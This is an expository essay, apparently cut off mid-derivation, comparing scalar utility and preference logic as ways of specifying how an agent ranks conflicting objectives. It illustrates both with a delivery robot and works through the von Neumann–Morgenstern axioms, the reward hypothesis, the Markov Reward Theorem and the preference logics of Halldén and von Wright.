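# Preference logics and scalar utility as ways to specify how an agent ranks conflicting objectives

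## Objectives, rewards and the three preference relations

Most agents, whether people, committees or machines, have more than one objective. An objective is one respect in which somebody judges outcomes or behaviour, such as safety, delivery time or energy use. When two objectives conflict, the agent needs a rule for choosing between them, and the two main ways to specify that rule are scalar utility and preference logic. With scalar utility, a designer gives the agent a single number to maximise. With preference logic, the designer states that one outcome is better than another, equally good or at least as good, and deduces further comparisons from those statements.

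The two traditions share a history. Earlier economists mostly held that a person prefers X to Y because X gives more pleasure, and they called the quantity of pleasure "utility". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure that quantity accurately, and argued that social scientists should confine themselves to comparisons. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, reintroduced numerical utilities but derived them from preferences, so modern defenders of utility also start from a ranking. Meanwhile, some philosophers treated comparisons as a subject for formal logic, and Sören Halldén (1957) and Georg Henrik von Wright (1963) proposed the first complete systems. The two traditions disagree about what kind of ranking an agent should have and whether a number expresses it well.

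### A delivery robot with three objectives

Take a robot that carries parcels through an office building. It has three yes-or-no objectives:

- S: the robot has no collision.
- D: it delivers the parcel.
- E: it saves battery, finishing above some set level of charge.

Each run ends in one of eight outcomes, labeled with three digits in the order S, D, E, where 1 means the objective was met and 0 means it was missed. A run that meets all three objectives is 111. A safe delivery that drains the battery is 110, and a delivery that involves a collision but doesn't drain the battery is 011.

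The eight outcomes form 28 pairs. In 19 of them, one outcome meets every objective the other meets and at least one more, as with 110 and 100. Anyone who values all three objectives can rank these pairs immediately. The objectives conflict in the other nine pairs, four of which consist of one outcome that is "delivered with a collision" (011 or 010) and one that is "undelivered without one" (101 or 100).

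The list of objectives leaves four questions open. The designer has to say whether avoiding a collision matters more than delivering the parcel, and whether the battery can change that ranking. For example, avoiding a collision alone (100) may be better than delivering the parcel alone (010), but not better than delivering it and also meeting the battery objective (011). The robot's actions lead to outcomes only with some probability, so the designer must also say how large a chance of collision, if any, is acceptable for a delivery. If the designer leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked, the robot still needs instructions for choosing between them.

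Simple rules for combining objectives give odd results here. One rule surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats all conflicts as cancelling out, which makes 011 and 100 equally good however bad the collision in 011 is. A majority rule makes 011 better because it meets two objectives and 100 meets only one. With yes-or-no objectives, majority rule amounts to counting the objectives met. Few designers would give battery charge the same weight as avoiding a collision, though equal votes may suit people with equal standing. Converting everything into a common unit and adding up avoids this problem, provided that somebody can defend the conversion rates.

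### Strict preference, indifference and weak preference

Three relations are enough to describe how an agent compares two outcomes x and y. Strict preference, x ≻ y, means x is better than y. Indifference, x ∼ y, means they are equally good. Weak preference, x ⪰ y, means x is either better than y or equally good.

Logicians usually take weak preference as basic and define the other two from it:

x ≻ y if and only if x ⪰ y and not y ⪰ x

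x ∼ y if and only if x ⪰ y and y ⪰ x

Any pair of outcomes therefore falls under one of four cases.

| Is x ⪰ y? | Is y ⪰ x? | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | x ≻ y |
| no | yes | y ≻ x |
| yes | yes | x ∼ y |
| no | no | x and y are incomparable |

An agent is indifferent between x and y if it ranks them as equals, and finds them incomparable if it does not rank them against each other at all. *Preference Modelling*, a 2005 survey chapter by Öztürk, Tsoukiàs and Vincke, gives incomparability its own symbol and traces it to missing information, uncertainty, ambiguity or conflict between dimensions.

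Some properties of these relations are usually taken as part of what the words mean. Strict preference is asymmetric: if x ≻ y, then not y ≻ x. Someone who claims to prefer tea to coffee and also coffee to tea, in the same circumstances and all things considered, is misusing the word "prefer". Indifference is symmetric (if x ∼ y, then y ∼ x) and reflexive (x ∼ x), and no pair can stand in both strict preference and indifference. All of these properties except reflexivity follow from the two definitions. For instance, if x ≻ y, then y ⪰ x is false, so y ≻ x, which requires it, is false too. Reflexivity needs the separate assumption that every outcome is at least as good as itself.

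Completeness and transitivity are different, because an agent could lack either one without any misuse of words.

**Completeness** means that for any x and y, x ⪰ y or y ⪰ x. It rules out the last row of the table. For the robot, it means that the designer has ranked all nine conflicting pairs, possibly with ties. Economists commonly assume completeness, although people often make everyday choices without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person who prefers A to B, C, D and E can choose A without a view on how the other four compare. Likewise, a robot that could always reach 111 would not need to rank 011 and 100, but missing rankings matter once the best outcome is unavailable.

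**Transitivity** means that if x ⪰ y and y ⪰ z, then x ⪰ z. Strict preference and indifference are then transitive too, and cycles such as x ≻ y ≻ z ≻ x are impossible. Many economists regard transitivity as a requirement of rationality, but there are well-known examples of people's preferences violating it. In one, a drinker faces 1,000 cups of coffee, with no sugar in the first cup, one grain in the second, and so on up to 999 grains. Nobody can taste a single grain, so the drinker is indifferent between each cup and the next, but may clearly prefer the first cup to the last.

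Transitivity also fails for the robot if the designer treats all nine conflicts as ties. Then 110 ∼ 001 and 001 ∼ 100, because the objectives disagree in both cases, so transitivity would require 110 ∼ 100. But 110 is better than 100, since it adds a delivery and gives up nothing.

A complete and transitive ranking orders all outcomes from worse to better, with ties allowed. A utility function u assigns each outcome a number so that u(x) > u(y) exactly when x ≻ y, and representation theorems state the conditions under which such a function exists. Only the order of the numbers matters to represent the ranking. If the ranking has three levels, the utilities 1, 2 and 3 express it just as well as 1, 2 and 1,000.

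### "Strong" and "weak" preference

The words "strong" and "weak" have more than one use in this literature, and some of the uses are incompatible.

"Strong preference" usually means strict preference, x ≻ y, regardless of intensity. A designer who thinks x very slightly better than y has a strong preference in this sense. "Strict" is the better word because "strong" can be misread as "intense".

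Some writers also use "strong preference" to mean that every outcome with property p is strictly better than every outcome with property q. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) lists this relation, marked ∀∀ ("for all, for all"), among several ways of extending a ranking of single outcomes to sets of outcomes, a step known as preference lifting. To strongly prefer "no collision" to "collision" in this sense, the designer must accept all 16 comparisons between an outcome without a collision and an outcome with one. The hardest to accept is 100 ≻ 011, which ranks a robot that avoids a collision but fails to deliver and runs down its battery above one that collides but meets the other two objectives. The other 15 follow from this one if preference is transitive and meeting more objectives is never worse.

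"Weak preference" usually means ⪰, "at least as good as", but it has another meaning in the outranking methods of operations research, which compare options pair by pair on several criteria. In *The Outranking Approach and the Foundations of ELECTRE Methods*, Roy (1991) uses the term when the decision-maker is sure that y is not strictly better than x, but cannot decide whether x is strictly better or the two are equal. If the decision-maker thinks either option could be strictly better, Roy calls them incomparable.

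Two thresholds can define Roy's weak preference on a single criterion. Suppose that the designer now measures battery charge in percentage points and sets the indifference threshold at 5 and the preference threshold at 10. A lead of 3 points then counts as indifference, a lead of 7 as weak preference in Roy's sense, and a lead of 12 as strict preference. The two meanings of "weak preference" differ even when an outcome is compared with itself. Every outcome is at least as good as itself, so x ⪰ x always holds, but x is not weakly preferred to itself in Roy's sense, because nobody hesitates over whether x is strictly better than x. Öztürk and colleagues also note that with Roy's intermediate relation included, one can no longer define all the relations from a single basic one, as the definitions above do with ⪰.

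A "weak ordering" is a complete and transitive ranking that allows ties, and a "strong ordering" is one without ties. "Weak" means only that ties are allowed, not that the ranking is vague or tentative, and a weak ordering can contain any number of strict preferences.

### Policies, rewards and expected return

So far the objects of comparison have been finished runs. A robot acts step by step, though, and cannot be sure where each step will lead. The standard model of this situation is the Markov decision process, or MDP. In the version that Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, set out, an MDP consists of:

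- a finite set of states and a finite set of actions;
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and action;
- a reward function;
- a probability distribution over starting states;
- a discount factor γ (gamma), at least 0 and below 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

A policy π is a rule for choosing the agent's action in each situation. The simplest policies assign one action to each state, but a policy may also choose actions at random with fixed probabilities, or depend on what happened earlier.

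A scalar reward is one number per step. It is Markovian if it depends only on the current state and action; Roijers and colleagues let it depend on the next state as well. The agent's task is to find a policy with the highest expected return J, which is the average, over everything that might happen, of the discounted sum of rewards:

J(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ the reward at the second, and E stands for the expected value.

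Suppose the robot is at a junction with a parcel. A shortcut through a busy corridor takes one step and saves battery, but brings a 10% chance of a collision. The parcel arrives either way, so the shortcut leads to 111 with probability 0.9 and to 011 with probability 0.1. A detour takes three steps and drains the battery, and leads to 110 for certain. On arrival the robot receives 10 for the delivery, minus 50 if it has had a collision and minus 1 if the battery is low. With γ = 0.9:

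J(shortcut) = 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 5

J(detour) = 0.9² × (10 − 1) = 7.29

The robot takes the detour. If the designer lowers the collision penalty from 50 to 20, the shortcut scores 8 and the robot takes it instead. The robot's choice changes at a penalty of 27.1.

Both penalties fit the same ranking of finished runs, 111 ≻ 110 ≻ 011. That ranking alone does not determine which way the robot should go. The size of the penalty also sets how much risk of the worst of the three outcomes is acceptable for a chance at the best. A designer who works with preference statements has to supply the same information another way, such as by ranking policies or probabilities of outcomes directly.

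A vector reward gives each objective its own number at every step. Suppose the robot receives −1 on the safety component for a collision, 1 on the delivery component for a delivery, and −1 on the energy component for a low battery. Each policy then has three expected returns, J1 for safety, J2 for delivery and J3 for energy.

| Policy | J1 (safety) | J2 (delivery) | J3 (energy) |
|---|---|---|---|
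| Shortcut | −0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Detour | 0 | 0.81 | −0.81 |

The detour is better on safety, and the shortcut is better on the other two. Roijers and colleagues explain that such vectors order policies only partially, and that choosing the best policy requires further information about priorities. One way to provide it is scalarisation, which combines the values into one. Weighting the columns by 50, 10 and 1 and summing them recovers the scalar version's 5 and 7.29.

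### The positions

Researchers disagree about how to supply that further information. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposes in his "reward hypothesis" that all goals can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. Roijers and colleagues quote this as the most direct statement of the scalar view. Preference logicians write the ranking as statements in a formal language and reason from them with explicit axioms. Some start from a priority base, a list of properties in order of importance: with S first, D second and E third, the robot compares two outcomes on the first property where they differ. Researchers in multi-objective planning often keep the vector, compute a set of good policies, and let a person choose among them. Defenders of absolute priority do not let one objective be traded off against the others. They either compare options on it first or make it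 a constraint that every acceptable policy must meet. Others, including Roy, allow that some pairs of options have no ranking.

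## The case for a single number

The case for scalar utility rests on a series of theorems. Each shows that an agent whose ranking meets certain conditions chooses as if it were maximising a number. Defenders argue that any sensible ranking should meet these conditions. The conditions are stricter in more realistic situations, where outcomes are uncertain and rewards arrive step by step.

### Turning a ranking into a number

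Any complete and transitive ranking of finitely many outcomes has a utility function. To build one, let u(x) be the number of outcomes strictly worse than x. If x ≻ y, then y and everything worse than y are worse than x, so u(x) > u(y). If x ∼ y, the same outcomes are worse than both, so u(x) = u(y).

For the delivery robot, a single number per outcome can represent any ranking the designer chooses for the nine conflicting pairs, provided the overall ranking is complete and transitive. One example is the priority ranking with S first, then D, then E, which is called a lexicographic order. Under that ranking, 111 has a utility of 7, 110 has a utility of 6, and so on down to 0 for 000.

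A ranking also needs to be complete and transitive to have a utility function in this sense, because any two numbers are comparable and "greater than" is transitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a looser representation for incomplete rankings, in which u(x) > u(y) whenever x ≻ y, but u(x) > u(y) does not imply x ≻ y. If the designer has no view on 101 and 110, such a function still gives each a number, and anyone who sees only the numbers will infer a preference or a tie that the designer never expressed.

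When the set of outcomes is infinite, a complete and transitive ranking may have no utility function. The economist Gérard Debreu gave an example in 1954. Suppose the designer measures safety and delivery on continuous scales, so that each outcome is a point (s, d) on the plane, and ranks the points lexicographically. More safety is always better, and delivery only breaks ties. Now suppose that some utility function u represented this ranking.

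1. At any safety level s, the outcome (s, 1) is better than (s, 0), so u(s, 1) is larger than u(s, 0). Between the two numbers lies an interval.
2. At any higher safety level s′, even (s′, 0) is better than (s, 1). The interval for s′ therefore lies entirely above the interval for s, and no two intervals overlap.
3. Every interval contains a rational number (a fraction of whole numbers). Pick one from each. Since the intervals don't overlap, each safety level gets a different rational number.
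4. There are uncountably many safety levels but only countably many rational numbers, so this is impossible, and u cannot exist.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) point out in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that a line has as many points as a square, so each point in the square could have its own number, but no way of assigning the numbers preserves the lexicographic order.

In practice, Debreu's example only slightly weakens the case for scalar utility, because a robot stores its measurements to finite precision. If it records safety (s) and delivery (d) as whole numbers from 0 to 999, then 1,000s + d represents the lexicographic order exactly. Debreu also proved that a complete and transitive ranking of points on the plane has a continuous utility function if the ranking has no sudden jumps. The lexicographic order does have jumps. For example, the outcomes (0.1, 0), (0.01, 0), (0.001,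 0) and so on are all better than (0, 1), but they approach (0, 0), which is worse than (0, 1).

### Adding chance

A utility function for sure outcomes contains only their order, which wasn't enough to choose between the shortcut and the detour. Von Neumann and Morgenstern therefore began with a ranking of lotteries, where a lottery gives each outcome a probability. The shortcut is a lottery with a 90% chance of 111 and a 10% chance of 011. They assumed completeness and transitivity, now for lotteries instead of sure outcomes, and added two axioms that hold for any lotteries p, q and r:

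- Independence: for any probability a above 0, p ⪰ q if and only if ap + (1 − a)r ⪰ aq + (1 − a)r.
- Continuity: if p ⪰ q ⪰ r, then there is a probability a for which ap + (1 − a)r ∼ q.

Here ap + (1 − a)r means playing lottery p with probability a and lottery r otherwise. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is that a ranking satisfies all four axioms if and only if some function u gives each outcome a number such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, so ratios of utility differences are meaningful, as they are for temperature. For example, the difference in utility between x and y might be three times that between y and z, which cannot be determined from the order of the outcomes alone.

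The proof shows what each axiom contributes. The best outcome is assigned a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. By continuity, every other outcome x is exactly as good as a gamble that gives the best outcome with some probability u(x) and the worst otherwise. Independence lets us replace each outcome in a lottery with its equivalent gamble, which reduces the lottery to an overall chance of the best outcome. That chance is the probability-weighted average of the u values, which is why expected utility is an average. Completeness and transitivity ensure that the agent can compare all these lotteries and that the comparisons are consistent.

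The collision penalty in the robot's reward expresses a break-even point. Ignoring the discount, the earlier reward gave 10 for 111, 9 for 110 and −40 for 011. A designer who accepts those values is indifferent between 110 for certain and a gamble with a 98% chance of 111 and a 2% chance of 011. If the penalty is 20 instead of 50, the acceptable chance of a collision rises to 5%. So when a designer decides how much collision risk is worth taking to save the battery, that decision also sets the penalty.

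People have disputed all four axioms, and independence drew the most suspicion at first. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) defends it with an example. If you prefer an apple to a banana, you should also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to one between a banana and chocolate. The two gambles are identical when the coin comes up chocolate, so only the other side of the coin can matter.

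Without independence, the robot may take a risk that its own rule would otherwise forbid. Suppose the designer sets a constraint instead of a penalty: among all plans with at most a 5% chance of a collision, the robot must choose the one that does best on delivery and battery. The shortcut has a 10% chance of a collision, so the robot takes the detour. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the robot leaves its dock, and the robot must commit to a route before the flip. The plan "take the shortcut if sent out" has only a 5% chance of a collision overall, and it saves battery, so the robot adopts it. If it is then sent out, it takes a 10% risk that the same rule forbids when there is no coin flip.

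This robot violates a principle that Bowling and colleagues call sequential consistency. A preference between two ways of continuing a history should not change when that history goes from hypothetical to certain. Independence implies sequential consistency, which they find much harder to reject than independence itself. The argument is strong for a single robot deciding what to do now. Someone allocating a fixed risk budget across many robots might still accept the violation, because for them the runs that never happened do free up risk for the others.

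Continuity is the axiom that makes a single number sufficient. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that without it, agents can still compare expected utilities, but the utilities may have to be vectors compared lexicographically, as Shakerinava and colleagues note. Defenders of continuity usually argue that people accept small risks of terrible outcomes all the time. If every trip through the corridor carries some risk of a collision and staying at the dock carries none, a robot that refuses any risk of collision will never deliver a parcel. A designer who sends the robot out has accepted some level of risk, and continuity requires only that there be a level at which the designer would be indifferent between sending it out and keeping it at the dock.

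Critics also dispute completeness, holding that some options cannot be ranked against each other. Bowling and colleagues note that alternative sets of axioms do without it. The best argument for completeness is practical, because the robot will go one way or the other at the junction and something has to determine which.

### The reward hypothesis

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem covers a single choice between lotteries, but reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error from rewards, needs a number at every step. Sutton's reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to "maximization of the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Bowling and colleagues point out that if we accept both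 the hypothesis and this definition, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence.

In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton made a related claim about intelligence rather than goals. They hypothesised that intelligence and its associated abilities, including perception, language, social intelligence and generalisation, "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". A squirrel's reward might be survival time, and a kitchen robot's might be positive feedback from its user. To pursue such a reward in a rich environment, the agent would need many different abilities.

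Silver and colleagues argue in *Reward is enough* (2021) that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, as well as different trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They regard the separate methods that other researchers build for multiple objectives or for risk as solutions to special cases. A solution to the general problem of maximising cumulative reward would cover those cases too, they argue, while a specialised solution usually doesn't generalise. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that vector rewards are the more general case, since a scalar is a vector with one component.

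The argument from generality is weaker than the argument from axioms. A scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives, but that doesn't show that the designer wants a weighted combination. To show that, one has to know which rankings a reward can represent.

### Five axioms for a reward at every step

Bowling and colleagues sought the exact conditions under which the reward hypothesis holds. They start with preferences over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, and over probability distributions of histories. These preferences do not depend on the environment, which only limits which histories can occur. A designer can therefore rank collisions and deliveries before knowing the layout of the building. They compare policies by the distribution of histories each one produces after n steps. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some n onwards,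 its distribution is at least as good.

The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are enough to guarantee that a reward exists. A transition t is one step, consisting of an observation and an action, and its reward after history h can be the change in utility, u(h followed by t) − u(h). This reward may depend on the agent's entire history, so an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it. A Markovian reward, which depends only on the latest transition, requires a fifth axiom.

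Write t·A for the distribution A with the transition t placed in front of every history. The axiom, called temporal γ-indifference, is that for all distributions A and B and every transition t:

1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) B ∼ 1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) A

Here γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that may differ between transitions but not between futures. In words, placing t in front of two possible futures multiplies the difference in value between them by γ(t). In terms of utilities:

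u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

The version with lotteries has the advantage of mentioning only preferences, so it doesn't presuppose the utilities that the theorem is meant to deliver.

Suppose that t is a one-step wait for the lift and that γ(t) = 1. The axiom then requires the designer to be indifferent between two fair coin flips, even if future A is far better than future B. In the first, the robot either waits and then gets A, or gets B immediately. In the second, it either waits and then gets B, or gets A immediately. Both flips give the same chance of waiting and the same chance of each future, so they differ only in which future is delayed. With γ(t) = 0.9, delay makes the difference between A and B smaller, and the axiom requires indifference when the probabilities are about 52.6% for waiting and 47.4% for not waiting.

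The Markov Reward Theorem states that a ranking satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are a utility function u, a reward r(t) for each transition and a discount γ(t) such that the ranking follows expected utility, the empty history has utility 0, and

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

for every transition t and history h. The key step of the proof is short. Let A be the history h and let B be the empty history, whose utility is 0. The fifth axiom then gives u(t·h) = u(t) + γ(t) u(h), and one only has to call u(t) the reward. The reward is unique up to its unit of measurement.

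The theorem covers several standard objectives because it lets the discount γ(t) depend on the transition. If γ(t) is always 1, the agent maximises total or average reward. If it is a constant below 1, the agent discounts in the ordinary way. If it is 0 for some transition, nothing after that transition counts, so the episode ends there. The delivery robot could have a discount of 0.9 for each step in the corridor and 0 on arrival. The ranking determines γ(t), so an engineer doesn't choose between these objectives separately. The theorem also accommodates Silviu Pitis's 2019 argument that a fixed discount cannot capture all the preferences one might consider rational.

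The fifth axiom is the easiest to violate by accident. Suppose the designer prefers that the robot continue its delivery rather than stop to call for help, but prefers the reverse after a collision. If t is the collision, placing t in front of the two futures reverses their order, and no γ(t) from 0 to 1 can do that. The designer can fix this by including a record of the collision in the robot's later observations, so that continuing after a collision and continuing without one are different histories. The reward in the earlier example already needed such a record, since the penalty on arrival depended on whether the robot had collided on the way.

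Bowling and colleagues also give a version of the theorem for rewards from a designer who sees more than the agent does. For example, a camera in the corridor might detect a bump that the robot's sensors miss, and the designer's preferences can then depend on that bump. They also discuss published examples of goals that no Markovian reward can express, and show how some of them break the fifth axiom or the rule for comparing policies.

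Others have described the result in stronger terms than Bowling and colleagues did. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) calls the hypothesis "axiomatically settled", although Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, had listed it as one of the field's dogmas. Bowling and colleagues neither affirm nor refute the hypothesis. They establish the conditions a ranking must meet for it to hold, and leave open whether everyone's goals meet them. Psychologists have shown at length that people's choices often violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that expressing a goal is different from behaving well in pursuit of it, but this answers the objection only if the designer can state a more coherent ranking than people's choices reveal.

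The theorem answers a common complaint about scalar rewards. Bowling and colleagues ask whether one number can capture all the nuances of how an autonomous taxi should balance safety, punctuality and energy use. It can if the designer's ranking satisfies the axioms, however intricate the ranking is. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, explain why by comparing rewards to the expressions of a language. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they order behaviour in the same way. A designer can therefore use a single number without assuming that safety and punctuality are amounts of some common substance.

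A number also has practical advantages. Abel and Ho note that Markovian rewards suit dynamic programming, a family of methods that find the best policy by working backwards from later states to earlier ones. Under the equation for u(t·h), the past doesn't affect which continuation is best, so the robot can work out the best route from the junction once and use it however it got there. Shakerinava and colleagues add that expected utility allows reliable comparisons between policies that fall short of the best. A designer who has only divided policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones can't tell which of the unacceptable ones are almost good enough and which are disastrous.

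### Choosing the robot's weights

For the delivery robot, the simplest scalar utility adds up the weights of the objectives the robot meets. Suppose the designer ranks S first, then D, then E, and gives them weights of 4, 2 and 1. Each weight is larger than the sum of those after it, so no combination of lower objectives can outweigh a higher one. Raising the weight on S to 400 would not change the ranking.

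| Outcome | Utility with weights 4, 2, 1 | Utility with weights 400, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | 7 | 403 |
| 110 | 6 | 402 |
| 101 | 5 | 401 |
| 100 | 4 | 400 |
| 011 | 3 | 3 |
| 010 | 2 | 2 |
| 001 | 1 | 1 |
| 000 | 0 | 0 |

Both columns reproduce the intended ranking of all eight outcomes, so a designer who tested either set of weights on all 28 pairs would find no mistakes.

The two sets of weights differ as soon as there is any risk. Compare a safe course that avoids a collision but achieves nothing else (100) with a risky course that is sure to deliver the parcel and save battery but has a collision with probability p. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, the safe course is worth 4. The risky course is worth 7 without a collision and 3 with one, so its expected utility is

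7(1 − p) + 3p = 7 − 4p

With a weight of 4 on safety (S), the risky option has an expected utility of 7 − 4p, where p is the chance of a collision, and the safe option has a utility of 4. The robot would therefore accept any chance of a collision below 75%, even though its designer put safety first. With a weight of 400 on S, the utilities are 403 − 400p and 400, and the limit falls to 0.75%.

Defenders of scalar utility see this as an argument for the number. The ranking "S first, then D, then E" leaves open how much risk a delivery is worth, and a designer has to decide that when choosing a weight. The same weights also apply to separate decisions. If the safe alternative is the detour, which delivers but drains the battery (110), the risky course gains only the battery, and the limits fall to 25% and 0.25%. A designer who would accept a 0.25% risk to save the battery, but 5% to gain the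 delivery as well, can calculate that delivery needs a weight of 19 rather than 2.

The weights don't have to favour one objective so heavily. In the opening example, avoiding a collision was better than only delivering the parcel, but not better than delivering it and saving the battery. Weights of 4, 3 and 2 produce that ranking. If battery charge matters more when the parcel hasn't been delivered, because the robot has to try again, the designer can drop the weights and give each of the eight outcomes its own utility. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't require utility to be a sum over objectives.

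Critics reply that the number settles how much risk is acceptable without anybody having considered the question. The designer who wrote 4, 2 and 1 was thinking about order, and the weights got the order right. The 75% figure never came up, and the designer may learn of it only when the robot hits someone. A colleague reviewing the code would also find the weights reasonable, since 4 is the largest.

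Both descriptions can be accurate, depending on where the weights came from. The proof of the theorem derives utilities from break-even points, so a designer who follows that procedure has considered the risks before writing down any number. A designer who picks convenient numbers in the right order skips the weighing of risks that gives those numbers their meaning. The critics' complaint therefore counts more against a common way of writing rewards than against scalar utility itself, and a designer can meet it by calculating the limits the weights imply and checking them before the robot runs.

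With weights of 2 and 1 on delivery and battery, the limit is 3 divided by the weight on S. A weight of 3 million lowers the limit to one in a million, but no finite weight lowers it to zero, so a designer who wants a limit of zero has to reject the continuity axiom.

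## The axioms of preference logic and the case for them

Weights of 4, 2 and 1 rank the robot's objectives, but they also set how much collision risk it would accept. A preference logic lets the designer specify only the comparisons. For example, the designer can state that a run without a collision is better than a run with one. This doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, so the robot can't choose between the shortcut and the detour from that statement alone, but the designer can see that the information is missing.

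Preference statements can also reveal disagreement, because they can contradict each other. Suppose a safety officer, a dispatcher and a technician each write down some of the robot's preferences. If their statements together imply a cycle, someone can find it by logic and ask them to resolve it. If each of them contributes a number instead, the sum always gives a consistent ranking, and nobody learns that they disagreed. With suitable axioms, a few statements can also settle many comparisons, and three are enough for 19 of the robot's 28 pairs of outcomes.

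A preference logic needs rules for turning preference statements into comparisons of complete situations, and most of the disputed axioms are rules of this kind. The robot's eight outcomes exclude each other, but people often compare things that can occur together. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, preferring a dog to a cat may mean that having a dog and no cat is better than having a cat and no dog. If the speaker already has a cat, it may mean that having both would be better than having just the cat.

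### Halldén's two theories

Halldén's *On the Logic of "Better"* (1957) extends ordinary propositional logic, in which letters such as p and q stand for statements, and ¬, ∧, ∨, → and ↔ mean "not", "and", "or", "if … then" and "if and only if". Halldén allowed ≻ and ∼ between statements. His Theory A, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, has eight postulates:

- Strict preference is asymmetric: p ≻ q → ¬(q ≻ p).
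- Strict preference is transitive: p ≻ q ∧ q ≻ r → p ≻ r.
- Indifference is reflexive (p ∼ p), symmetric (p ∼ q → q ∼ p) and transitive (p ∼ q ∧ q ∼ r → p ∼ r).
- Equals can replace each other: p ≻ q ∧ q ∼ r → p ≻ r.
- Expansion holds for strict preference: p ≻ q ↔ (p ∧ ¬q) ≻ (q ∧ ¬p).
- Expansion holds for indifference: p ∼ q ↔ (p ∧ ¬q) ∼ (q ∧ ¬p).

The usual argument for transitivity goes back to Ramsey. In one version, a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for each swap to a stamp she prefers. She starts with A and swaps it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has her original stamp and 30 cents less, and the dealer can start again. The argument assumes that she will always pay something for the next swap, whatever she has lost so far. A robot with cyclic preferences over three routes could waste its battery in the same way, by turning back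 at every junction.

Under expansion, preferring a dog to a cat means preferring a dog without a cat to a cat without a dog. Expansion also implies contraposition, which says that if p ≻ q, then ¬q ≻ ¬p. This follows because both formulas expand to the same preference, for "p and not q" over "q and not p".

Halldén's Theory A and Theory B define indifference differently. In Theory A, p ∼ q means that whatever is better than one is better than the other, and whatever is worse than one is worse than the other. In Theory B, p ∼ q means only that neither is better, so every pair is either ranked or tied, and no pair is incomparable. Indifference is transitive in both theories, so a designer who leaves all nine of the robot's conflicts unranked runs into a contradiction under Theory B, where they count as ties. Theory A allows the designer to leave them unranked.

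Theory B also has a smaller language, without "and" or "or" inside a comparison, and uses contraposition as a postulate instead of expansion. To decide whether a formula is a theorem, Halldén's procedure is to assume the opposite and draw consequences until a contradiction appears. For example, it shows that in Theory B nobody can consistently prefer one feature to another while being indifferent to each. Suppose a designer doesn't care whether the robot is red (p ∼ ¬p) or whether it plays a jingle (q ∼ ¬q), but prefers red to the jingle (p ≻ q). By contraposition, ¬q ≻ ¬p, and since ¬p ∼ p, also ¬q ≻ p. But p ≻ q and q ∼ ¬q give p ≻ ¬q, a contradiction.

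### Von Wright's five principles

Von Wright's *The Logic of Preference* (1963) keeps asymmetry, transitivity and expansion, and adds two principles. *The Logic of Preference and Decision Supporting Systems* (Cvetković, 1994) and *Everything Else Being Equal* (van Benthem, Girard and Roy, 2008) restate the system, with small differences in the principle for "or".

The first addition is disjunctive distribution. Under this principle, (p ∨ q) ≻ (r ∨ s) holds if and only if each of p ∧ ¬r ∧ ¬s and q ∧ ¬r ∧ ¬s is better than each of ¬p ∧ ¬q ∧ r and ¬p ∧ ¬q ∧ s. The simpler version that van Benthem and colleagues give is easier to read:

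(p ∨ q) ≻ r ↔ (p ≻ r) ∧ (q ≻ r)

p ≻ (q ∨ r) ↔ (p ≻ q) ∧ (p ≻ r)

If you prefer flying to taking a bus or a train, you prefer flying to the bus and you prefer flying to the train.

The second addition is amplification. For any r that does not occur in p or q:

p ≻ q ↔ [(p ∧ r) ≻ (q ∧ r)] ∧ [(p ∧ ¬r) ≻ (q ∧ ¬r)]

So a preference for p over q has to hold both when r is true and when r is false, but it implies nothing about cases in which r differs between the two sides.

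Von Wright defended expansion by treating preferences as attitudes to change. Preferring p to q means that if you have both, you would rather lose q than p. If you have neither, you would rather gain p than q. If you have only p, you would rather keep it than swap it for q, and if you have only q, you would rather swap. In all four situations, the choice is between ending up with p alone and ending up with q alone.

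Together the principles give a method for testing whether a conclusion follows from some premises:

1. Expand every comparison.
2. Use distribution to remove "or".
3. Use amplification to add the missing letters, until both sides of every comparison describe complete situations.
4. Check whether the premises could be true and the conclusion false without violating asymmetry or transitivity.

Because the method is mechanical, Cvetković could write a program that takes a person's preferences and works out which situation to choose.

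### What the method settles for the robot

Let p stand for "delivered" and q for "collision". The designer prefers delivery to no delivery (p ≻ ¬p) and no collision to a collision (¬q ≻ q). Does it follow that the designer prefers delivery to a collision, p ≻ q?

Expansion turns the conclusion into p ∧ ¬q ≻ ¬p ∧ q. It leaves the premises as they are, and amplification splits each of them in two. From p ≻ ¬p:

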